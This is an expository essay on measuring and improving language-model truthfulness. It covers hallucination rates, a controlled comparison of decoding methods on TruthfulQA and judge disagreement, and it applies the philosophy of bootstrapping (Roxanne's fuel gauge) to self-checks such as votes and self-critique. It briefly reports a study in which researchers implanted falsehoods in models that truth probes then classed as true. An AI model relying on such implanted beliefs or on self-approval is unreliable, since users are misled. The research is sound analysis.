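Companies can also train models to decline more readily, and the leading models of late 2026 differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure it. The test asks for exact facts without access to tools, and the prompt tells the model that declining is better than answering wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of questions with a wrong answer among all those the model didn't get fully right:

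rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports guessing rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's newest models guess far more, at 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Every model gets the same instruction, so these gaps show that a simple request for caution works much better on some models than on others.

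A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, while Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy at 65 percent. The published scores for two stronger models allow a closer comparison. The figures below are approximate, because they are calculated from rounded scores:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
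|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong (%) | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right (%) | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate (%) | 69 | 11 |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 46 | 54 |

Claude answers more questions correctly than Gemini but makes more than four times as many false statements. Gemini has the better net score, which subtracts as much for a mistake as it adds for a right answer. If the penalty were less than about half as large, Claude would score higher.

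A model can guess less often without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The two models have different weights, so the improvement came from training. It still shows what a real improvement looks like on such a test, with more true statements as well as fewer false ones.

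Caution can also raise broader scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's high ranking on the company's Intelligence Index partly to its low hallucination rate. In the version of the index described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. A model could get the full 5 percent by declining every question.

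### Several methods on one model

Most of the methods in earlier sections come from separate studies with different models and baselines. Ao Sun compared 15 of them in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). The main tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Each score below is the share of answers that the judge marked as both truthful and informative. The adapter is a small network, trained on other questions, that adjusts the probability of each token.

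| Method | Questions | Greedy (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Steering, best of 4 settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Trained adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning before answering | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 |

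DoLa, contrastive decoding and steering all scored slightly below greedy decoding. Losses of one or two points on 100 or 200 questions could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that these methods reduce truthfulness. They also don't refute the large gains in the original studies, which started from much weaker models such as LLaMA 7B and Alpaca. Sun suggests that training a model to follow instructions may already achieve much of what these methods can.

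The separate marks for truthfulness and informativeness show what contrastive decoding did. It raised truthfulness from 66 to 93 percent, which on its own would be one of the largest gains in this field. But the share of informative answers fell from 69 to 61 percent. The published percentages are enough to work out how the 100 answers divide up:

| | Greedy | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
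| True and informative | 59 | 57 |
| True but uninformative | 7 | 36 |
| False but informative | 10 | 4 |
| False and uninformative | 24 | 3 |

The model gave 27 fewer false answers, 29 more that were true but uninformative, and slightly fewer that were both true and informative. When Sun strengthened the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76 to 42 percent, and truthfulness showed no clear trend.

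Reasoning before answering gave the largest gain among the methods in the first table. A version limited to 64 tokens scored 75 percent with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones, so length doesn't explain the gain. Order seems to matter, since the model scored 59.5 percent when it answered first and explained afterwards. Revision scored 73.5 percent both with and without a written critique, which fits the earlier evidence that much self-correction is really a second attempt.

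Reasoning also helped on TriviaQA, where neither caution nor a habit of rejecting popular beliefs should raise the score. It raised Llama 3 8B from 75.6 to 81.2 percent and Qwen2.5 7B from 62.8 to 78.8 percent. On TruthfulQA, however, Qwen scored 75.5 percent with reasoning and 76.1 without. Llama 3.3 70B, which already got 90 percent of the TriviaQA questions right, gained only about two points. Ma and Hewitt found a gain of less than one point from a similar prompt, which is consistent with these results because their models already reasoned by default.

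### The same answers under three judges

TruthfulQA's open-ended answers need a judge, and most studies now use another language model. Sun had three models judge the same 817 greedy answers and the revisions of them made through self-critique. The last two columns show the change in score, in percentage points, for revisions shorter and longer than the original answer, respectively.

| Judge | Greedy (%) | Revised (%) | Shorter revisions | Longer revisions |
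|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen 235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

Self-critique raised the score by 3.1 points when Llama judged the answers and lowered it by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra did. Almost all of the difference came from the longer revisions. The test limited first answers to 128 tokens and revisions to 256, so 595 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 revisions. Llama may have scored the revisions higher for being complete. Longer answers also contain more claims, which gives a judge that rejects an answer for any false claim more chances to find one. Sun proposes this second explanation but had no data on individual claims to test it.

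GPT-6 Astra is by far the most capable of the three and probably knows more of the relevant facts, but it isn't necessarily the right judge because it may mark small slips more harshly than a person would. There were no human verdicts to check the judges against. Astra and Llama agreed on 68 percent of 1,634 answers from greedy decoding and the adapter. If each had passed as many answers as it did but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 48 percent.

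Changing the judge's instructions also changes the score. With three wordings of the instructions, Llama as the judge passed between 76 and 83 percent of the same 100 greedy answers. Running the same judge again can also reverse a small effect. Llama first scored the adapter two points below greedy decoding, then one point above it when it judged the same answers again. Neither difference was significant.

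Only Llama judged the answers behind the 12-point gain from reasoning, because Sun could not recover their text for another judge to score. The TriviaQA results are more reliable, since judging a short answer with a known correct form takes less discretion.

### Overlap, baselines, refusals and chance

A method that needs training can score higher because its training data included test questions. Sun's adapter appeared to gain 7.5 points when 27 percent of the TruthfulQA questions were in its training data. When trained on a different dataset, it gained 1 point on 100 questions and lost 2 on all 817. Memorised answers are the obvious explanation, but in another of Sun's experiments, a simpler version of the adapter scored 62.5 percent with no overlap and 59.5 percent with 27 percent overlap. Both experiments were small, so they give reason to check for overlap but don't establish how much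 it inflates a score.

Without a baseline, a trivial gain can look like a discovery. On the first 100 questions, the adapter gained 1 point, while sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gained 2. Neither produced a significant gain on the full test. Changing the temperature requires no training, so a method that does require training should at least beat it.

Refusals can distort the comparison in either direction. In another run on 200 questions, the adapter had one more success than greedy decoding (119 against 118). Refusals count as uninformative, so greedy decoding could not score on the 15 questions it declined. The adapter succeeded on six of those 15 but had five fewer successes than greedy decoding on the other 185, so its small lead came from answering questions that greedy decoding had declined.

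Chance alone can produce a gain of several points on a small test. When two methods answer the same N questions, only the questions where their results differ affect the comparison. If the new method wins on w of them and loses on l, the gain is (w − l)/N, and the margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(w + l) / N

With Llama as the judge, self-critique won on 68 of the 817 questions and lost on 43, a gain of 3.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.5. If only 100 questions were used and the win and loss rates stayed the same, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so a real gain of this size would usually be indistinguishable from luck.

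The order of the questions matters too. With one prompt that told it to act as a fact-checker, Llama 3 8B scored 93 percent on the first 100 questions but 80.2 percent on all 817. Results from the first 100 or 200 questions may therefore be unrepresentative, as well as having wide margins of error. The gain from self-critique shrank from 12 points on 100 questions to 3.1 on the full set, though a change in the prompt may account for part of the drop.

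Sun's study has several of the weaknesses it describes. DoLa's official code would not run on Llama 3, so Sun rewrote it, and the steering method is also a reimplementation. A faithful copy with better settings might have a larger effect. The tested models all date from 2024, have at most 70 billion parameters and don't write out their reasoning by default. Sun did not run every test on every model, and some records omit the number of questions a score covers. The comparison is strongest for the adapter and self-critique, for which the answers to all 817 questions are still available, and much weaker for DoLa, contrastive decoding and steering.

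### What TruthfulQA rewards

The fact-checker prompt gained 19.1 points over greedy decoding on the full test, more than any other method in the study with results on all 817 questions. Sun left it out of the main comparison because it tells the model to question common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests. A person who asks about a new drug or a local bylaw might get no benefit from it. Like steering, it might also lead a model to reject popular beliefs that are true.

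On the first 100 questions, a prompt with a milder hint, to consider misconceptions, scored 82 percent, and one that only asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 83. So the match between prompt and test can't explain the whole benefit of reasoning, but it could explain much of the fact-checker's extra ten points on those questions.

The test is also out of date. Its questions targeted GPT-3's weaknesses, and Sun notes that instruction-tuned models now score between 55 and 83 percent. These models no longer repeat the easier misconceptions, and the remaining differences in score are often smaller than the disagreement between two judges.

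TruthfulQA's two main scores also reward opposite behaviour. The truthfulness score counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can raise it by declining to answer. The other score, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, gives "I have no comment" the same zero as a confident falsehood, so a model that isn't sure loses nothing by guessing. In the example at the start of this section, declining the 30 doubtful questions would raise the first score from 60 to 82 percent and lower the second from 60 to 52 percent. If a study published its counts of right, wrong and declined answers, readers could apply whatever penalty for mistakes suits their own use.

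## The bootstrapping problem and self-verification

Researchers can measure how often a method gives true answers because they have an answer key or a judge. Someone who asks a model a question whose answer they can't look up has neither. They may know only that the model gave the same answer ten times, or that it checked its answer and found nothing wrong. Philosophers have long asked whether a source's own output can show that the source is reliable, and much of the recent debate focuses on an example about a car's fuel gauge.

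### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne whose fuel gauge is in fact reliable, though she has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), sets out how she reasons each time she looks at it:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the contents of the tank on this occasion.

A woman looks at a gauge to learn what it reads, and she trusts that reading to learn how full the tank is. From these two beliefs she concludes that the reading matches the level in the tank. The reading changes from day to day, but she always concludes that it matches. After many days she has a long record of matches and no mismatches, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the level with a dipstick.

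Vogel used the case to challenge reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most versions add that the person must have no reason to doubt the belief. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, and so are deducing a match from the two beliefs and generalising from a long record. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable. That is hard to accept, because a broken gauge would have given her the same perfect record.

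Blaming the generalisation at the end doesn't help, because the problem can arise without it. In Titelbaum's example, Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she needs only one glance to "prove" that it is always right.

People can make Roxanne's mistake with a language model. In the *Self-Refine* experiments, ChatGPT solved about three-quarters of the math problems but found no errors in 94 percent of its solutions. A user who treated those verdicts as a track record would have concluded that the model solved about 94 percent of the problems.

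### Knowledge that comes too easily

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. Such theories are popular because people seem to learn things by looking long before they have any opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. But these theories also let people use those early beliefs to establish that the source is reliable, which Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge.

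Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives an example in which someone holds up coloured cards across a room. The first card looks red to you, so you conclude that it is red, and therefore that your colour vision worked. You do the same with the other cards and conclude that your colour vision is reliable. A person to whom red things always looked green would pass this test too.

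A single reading can also seem to rule out tampering with the instrument. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* describes a tenant who reads a temperature of 73 on a thermometer. If the temperature is 73, the landlord has not rigged the thermometer to show a false 73. The logic is sound, but nobody should rule out a rigged thermometer by reading it.

### Asking the source about itself

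In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, which is asking a source directly whether it is reliable. Roxanne never asks her gauge this, but someone can ask a person or a language model. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every yes-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid had already called it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

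Barnett argues that Roxanne and Raymond make the same mistake. In his view, nobody is justified in trusting a source on any subject, including its own reliability, without some prior reason to think it reliable. Philosophers who accept that Roxanne may believe her tank is full must reject some later step in her reasoning, and Barnett argues that each way of doing so has problems. For instance, if she may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, it is hard to explain why she may not believe that the two match.

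Raymond's question is still of some use. Suppose the three kinds of islander are equally common. Every knight and every knave would say yes, and so would half the fools. A yes therefore raises the probability that the man is a knight from 33 to 40 percent, and all of that increase comes from ruling out the fools who would have said no. If Raymond instead asks whether two plus two is four, a correct answer raises the probability to 67 percent, and five correct answers to questions like it raise it to 97 percent. These questions work better because Raymond already knows the answers, so a knave can't pass. He also never has to take the man's word for anything, because he relies on knowing how each kind of islander answers.

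Asking a source again is another tempting way to check it. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a person who tests their memory of a timetable against a mental image of the same timetable. He compared this to a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a story. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* lists the comparison beside Wittgenstein's remark that justification means appealing to something independent.

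Sampling a model again can expose an answer that depended on chance, but not a mistake that the weights make likely every time. Checking a newspaper against a second copy has the same limitation. It can reveal that a smudge turned a 3 into an 8, but not that the reporter got the story wrong.

### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum's explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping starts from an old idea, that an inquiry can't support a conclusion if it could never have undermined it. He calls an inquiry that breaks this rule a no-lose investigation. A person who investigates a claim conducts one if three things hold:

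1. Before the investigation, she has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for rejecting it.
3. She knows in advance that, if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation, except in a few odd cases, such as when the person forgets evidence along the way. If Roxanne understands and believes reliabilism, her procedure meets all three conditions. She knows before she starts that every reading will count as a match.

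His other example is about a king who hears a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, using true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. Giacomo will obey because the penalty for disobedience is death. He talks all evening, and his stories happen to be true. The king has still learned nothing about the rumour, since he would have heard much the same thing if it had been false.

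A capable model can write a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, so asking it to explain why its answer is correct gives little reason to believe the answer. Asking it to look for a mistake is better, as long as it sometimes finds one.

Titelbaum judges whether a test is fair by what the person knows beforehand. Someone who drills for oil where there happens to be oil is bound to find it, but the drilling is still a fair test because, as far as the driller knew, the well might have been dry.

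Titelbaum traces the idea to Karl Popper, who held that a test of a theory must be able to refute it, and to Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Nozick's condition explains the gauge case well, since Roxanne would have trusted a broken gauge too. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some ordinary knowledge gained by generalising fails this test, so Nozick's condition is probably too strict as a definition of knowledge.

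The encyclopedia also reports Alvin Goldman's reply that if our eyesight were unreliable at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. Only a systematic fault would go unnoticed. Similarly, comparing a language model's samples exposes mistakes that vary between samples, but not those the model repeats.

Some theories of justification do rule out no-lose investigations, for example by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. Suppose Roxanne finishes her investigation and finds that she has no justification for trusting the gauge. She knows that she would have had it if the gauge were reliable, so she can infer that it is unreliable. But under the second condition, she will never have grounds for that conclusion, so she must end up with justification for trusting the gauge whatever happens. She can work this out before she starts,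 so she has the justification from the beginning, which contradicts the first condition.

Reliabilists can't use this argument, because on their view Roxanne's justification depends on whether the gauge works, and she can't tell that by looking at it. A user who sees only a model's answers is in the same position.

### Finding the faulty step

Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010 that Roxanne breaks a general rule of reasoning, which he calls No Feedback. As Cohen describes the rule, if evidence doesn't support a conclusion by itself, a reasoner can't reach that conclusion through an intermediate one drawn from the same evidence. Roxanne's list of gauge readings gives no support by itself to the claim that the gauge is reliable, so she can't reach that claim through beliefs about the tank that she drew from the list.

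Cohen objects that the rule also blocks steps that seem harmless. A card's looking red doesn't by itself show that its apparent colour matches its real one, so the rule would let you believe that the card looks red and is red, but not that the two colours match. Weisberg could apply the rule only to generalisations, but then it would not block Titelbaum's version, in which Roxanne needs only a single glance and no generalisation.

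Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that Weisberg's rule forbids too much. They think fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning, taken from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to defend reliabilism. A milder rule is attractive because scientists often use part of a theory to interpret the measurements that test it.

Weisberg also thought the problem remains even if the person already knows the source is reliable. Starla, for example, knows the *Times* is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, and counts it as a small success for the paper, which makes her slightly more confident in the second sentence. She isn't entitled to that extra confidence. Cohen agreed, but had a simpler explanation. Starla expected the first sentence to be true before she opened the paper, and reading it told her only what the sentence was.

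Starla's mistake is probably easier to make with a language model than Roxanne's. Suppose tests show that a model is right 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question. A user who then reads a hundred of its answers and finds them all plausible has no reason to raise that figure, unless they know enough about the subject to spot a wrong one.

In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen defends reliabilism by denying that Roxanne's reasoning meets its standard. Her procedure always leads to the conclusion that a gauge is reliable, whether or not it is. It therefore often produces false beliefs, so a reliabilist can reject it as an unreliable process.

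Vogel had anticipated this defence and objected that it depends on how one classifies the process. Roxanne's reasoning is unreliable if it is classed as bootstrapping in general, but reliable if it is classed as reasoning from a good gauge. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere. A woman who recognises a maple through a closed window is using good eyesight, which is reliable, but she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually isn't. Reliabilists therefore already need a principled way to choose the right description, and Briesen expects a good one to count bootstrapping as unreliable. His defence depends on the prospects for solving that older problem.

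Briesen's argument suggests testing any procedure meant to certify a model by running it on a bad one. If a weak model gives itself the same high marks as a strong one, neither model's marks are evidence of its quality.

### Circularity or scepticism

People can't confirm every source before trusting it, because each confirming source would need confirming too. Since they have only a limited number of sources, they eventually have to rely on an unconfirmed one or reason in a circle. The philosopher William Alston argued that this is unavoidable for basic sources such as perception and memory, because every test of the senses uses the senses.

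Some philosophers therefore accept some circularity. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, the view that we know little or nothing, and that scepticism is worse. Melchior adds a third option, that people can know some facts without knowing what obviously follows from them, but finds it unattractive too. In *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012), Kallestrup finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge unconvincing and argues that a more general kind of circularity affects all such reasoning.

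In a later paper, Cohen tries to solve this problem. Before you see a card, you can suppose that it looks red and, by the ordinary rule for judging colours, conclude under that supposition that it is red. So even before looking, you have some reason to believe that if the card looks red, it is red. On this account, bootstrapping seems worthless because it only repeats a justification you already had.

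In *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, Van Cleve (2015) replies that the experience of seeing red justifies the belief that a card is red. Someone who merely supposes that a card looks red isn't having that experience, so the supposition justifies nothing.

This dispute matters less for a language model than for eyesight, because the case for tolerating circularity depends on having no alternative. People cannot check their senses as a whole without relying on them, but they can usually check a model against books, records and experiments, just as Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

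Circular arguments also can't remove a doubt that a person already has, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and defenders of such arguments tend to accept this limit. If you have reason to think your colour vision is faulty, you can't restore your trust in it by looking at more colours. Language models have a long record of confident falsehoods, so most users start with a reason for doubt that Roxanne did not have.

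### How much a passed check is worth

Titelbaum's conditions separate investigations that can fail from those that can't. Most checks on a language model can fail, so we need a measure of how much it means when an answer passes. The standard one is a ratio:

weight of a pass = (chance of passing if the answer is right) / (chance of passing if the answer is wrong)

The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Passing a check multiplies those odds by the ratio of the check's chance of passing a right answer to its chance of passing a wrong one. For example, if a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right, the odds are 1.5 before any check. A strict check might have a 90% chance of passing a right answer and a 30% chance of passing a wrong one, while for a lenient check the chances might be 90% and 80%.

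| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass (of 60) | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that pass (of 40) | 12 | 32 |
| Weight of a pass | 3 | 1.125 |
| Right among answers that pass (%) | 82 | 63 |
| Right among answers that fail (%) | 18 | 43 |

Both checks approve 90 percent of the right answers, so a demonstration using only right answers would make them look equally good. But a pass on the strict check raises the probability that an answer is right from 60 to 82 percent, while a pass on the lenient one raises it only to 63. A fail on the lenient check is more informative than a pass, though the answer is still right 43 percent of the time.

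The table also shows why a check that no answer can fail is worthless. The check doesn't change the answers, so 60 of the 100 are right either way. If all 100 pass, 60 percent of the passing answers are right, the same as before the check. The share of right answers can be higher among those that pass only if it is lower among those that fail.

A check that can fail may still be uninformative. If it rejected 30 percent of answers at random, its ratio would be 0.7/0.7, or 1, and a pass would be no evidence that an answer was true. This check would still satisfy Titelbaum's test, so the ratio is the more demanding standard.

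Checks are independent if, among right answers and among wrong answers separately, passing one makes passing another no more likely. The ratios of independent checks multiply, so passing two strict ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9 and raises the probability to 93 percent. It takes ten passes on independent lenient checks to outweigh one pass on a strict check. If the second strict check always gives the same verdict as the first, passing it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 82 percent.

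### Votes and self-critiques

A vote among 25 samples can come out evenly split, and a model can find fault with its own draft. Neither is a no-lose investigation in the strict sense. But results from earlier sections make it possible to estimate or limit the weight of a pass for several such checks, and most of the figures are low:

| Check | Passes if right (%) | Passes if wrong (%) | Weight of a pass |
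|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT approves its own math solution | at most 100 | at least 76 | at most 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku approves its own GSM8K solution | at most 100 | 90 | at most 1.1 |
| At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agree on a GPQA question | – | – | about 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 accepts a basketball score it is shown | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |

The ChatGPT figure is a limit because the study reported only the overall approval rate. If a quarter of the solutions were wrong and all the complaints were about wrong ones, the model still approved 76 percent of its mistakes. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its 148 errors, so even if it had approved every right solution, its approval would have been almost no evidence that a solution was right. The GPT-4.1 figure comes from comparing the accuracy of all its votes (48 percent) with the accuracy of those where at least 80 percent of the samples agreed (52 percent).

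The study that tested Claude also found that GPT-3.5 labelled 82 percent of its own wrong solutions as wrong. The test left out right solutions, so it tells us very little about how much weight GPT-3.5's approval deserves. That weight is the rate at which it approves right solutions divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. It would be 1 if GPT-3.5 also rejected 82 percent of its right solutions, and about 5.5 if it approved them all.

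The high figure for GPT-5.4 is for altered scores, and it would probably be lower for the model's own mistakes. When a model repeats an error in every sample, the wrong answer passes every time, so agreement has a weight of at most 1 and a vote cannot expose the error.

Estimating a model's accuracy from the share of its samples that match the majority answer is circular, because it treats the model's own answer as the truth. On GPQA, this method would put GPT-4.1's accuracy at 89 percent, the average share of its samples that matched its most frequent answer, but that answer was right only 48 percent of the time. On a yes-no question, the more common answer always has at least half the samples, so the estimate can never fall below 50 percent, even for a model that is always wrong.

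### Check questions, consistency searches and probes

In the Chain-of-Verification example, the model wrongly lists Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. He stays on the list only if the model also answers "New York" when asked separately where he was born. Passing this check should therefore be good evidence against a careless slip, but much weaker evidence against an error the model repeats because it associates Bloomberg so strongly with New York.

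The wording of a check question can matter for the same reason. The model is more likely to repeat the association when asked "Was Bloomberg born in New York?" and more likely to say Boston when asked "Where was Bloomberg born?" The second question resembles asking the islander about something other than himself, except that the user still doesn't know the right answer. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the user can't tell which from the conflict alone.

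Searches for a consistent set of answers do worse on this test than one might expect. Internal Coherence Maximization removes contradictions as it searches, so it nearly always ends with few or none. Like Roxanne's perfect record, this consistency is a product of the procedure. A high mutual predictability score is more informative, since not every set of answers can achieve one. But how strongly it supports the answers depends on how often false sets score as highly, and a set of popular misconceptions might well do so.

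Contrast-Consistent Search has a similar weakness, because a probe can satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. A low loss is therefore almost no evidence that the probe tracks truth. The evidence that it sometimes does came from comparing its output with human labels.

An ordinary truth probe isn't a case of self-verification, because it uses labels from the start. The person who trains it has already checked some of its readings against the facts. The remaining risk is that those checks don't cover the errors that matter. When Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods in models, probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified them as true. For errors of that kind, passing the probe multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 1 or less, however well the probe did on its training questions.

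### Putting a dipstick in the tank

Finding out how strongly a pass supports an answer means measuring both chances, which requires questions with known answers. An evaluator has the model answer the questions, runs the check on every answer, and counts how many of the right answers and how many of the wrong ones passed. The wrong answers should be the model's own, for the same reason that the basketball figure is doubtful.

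This is harder with a good model because it makes few mistakes. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right, only 20 answers can be used to measure how often wrong answers pass. Suppose 6 of the 20 do. The best estimate of the chance that a wrong answer passes is 0.3, but the true chance could easily be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5. If right answers pass with a chance of 0.9, they could be anywhere from less than 2 to about 6 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. A 95 percent accurate model would need 400 questions to produce the same 20 mistakes.

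The questions used to test a check must also resemble those that users will ask later. Test questions cover facts that somebody could confirm, and these tend to be well documented. A check that works on them may do worse on questions about an obscure person or a local regulation, where the model may make different kinds of mistakes. Applying the measured ratio to new questions is still a generalisation, but it is based on comparisons that could have shown that the check doesn't work.

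Philosophers often say that a dipstick used to check a fuel gauge has to be independent of the gauge, but Titelbaum complains that they seldom explain what this means. He suggests that it partly means the person checking can tell when the result is negative. For a language model, it also matters whether the check shares the model's errors. A second model is a poor check if it learned the same misconceptions, and models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers.

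Melchior describes a version of this problem with two thermometers. If a person may use each thermometer to confirm the other, with no other evidence for either, then Roxanne may do the same with Monday's gauge and Tuesday's gauge by treating them as two instruments. Vogel set out to reject that reasoning. Melchior concludes that the pair needs a third source. Two samples from one model are much like Monday's gauge and Tuesday's. Two different models are a better pair, but they too must be checked against known answers at some point.

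### A better answer and a justified one

Roxanne's gauge works, so she will seldom run out of fuel if she plans her journeys by it, and her bootstrapping doesn't change that. She is mistaken about how much reason she has to trust the gauge, not about how accurate it is.

The same distinction applies to inference-time methods. The strict check turns a set of answers that is 60 percent right into a smaller set that is 82 percent right. It would do this even if nobody knew that it approves right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. But a user who doesn't know these probabilities can't tell the strict check from the lenient one by looking at the results, because both return a list of approved answers. A user with the strict check gets better answers, but has no more reason to trust them than a user with the lenient check has to trust theirs.

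Philosophers would disagree about whether to call the first user's beliefs justified. Many reliabilists would say they are, because a reliable process produced them. Barnett would say they aren't, because the user had no prior reason to think the process reliable. Both sides could agree that a developer who has measured the two chances can, unlike either user, say how confident a person should be in an approved answer and notice if the check stops working on a new kind of question.

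Measurement can also justify a person's confidence without improving any answers. Someone who learns that a check has a weight of 1.125 still has the same list of approved answers, 63 percent of them right, but now knows not to treat the list as verified. If they want to believe fewer false statements, that knowledge may help as much as a better method would, since they can look up the answers that matter most and be less confident in the rest.
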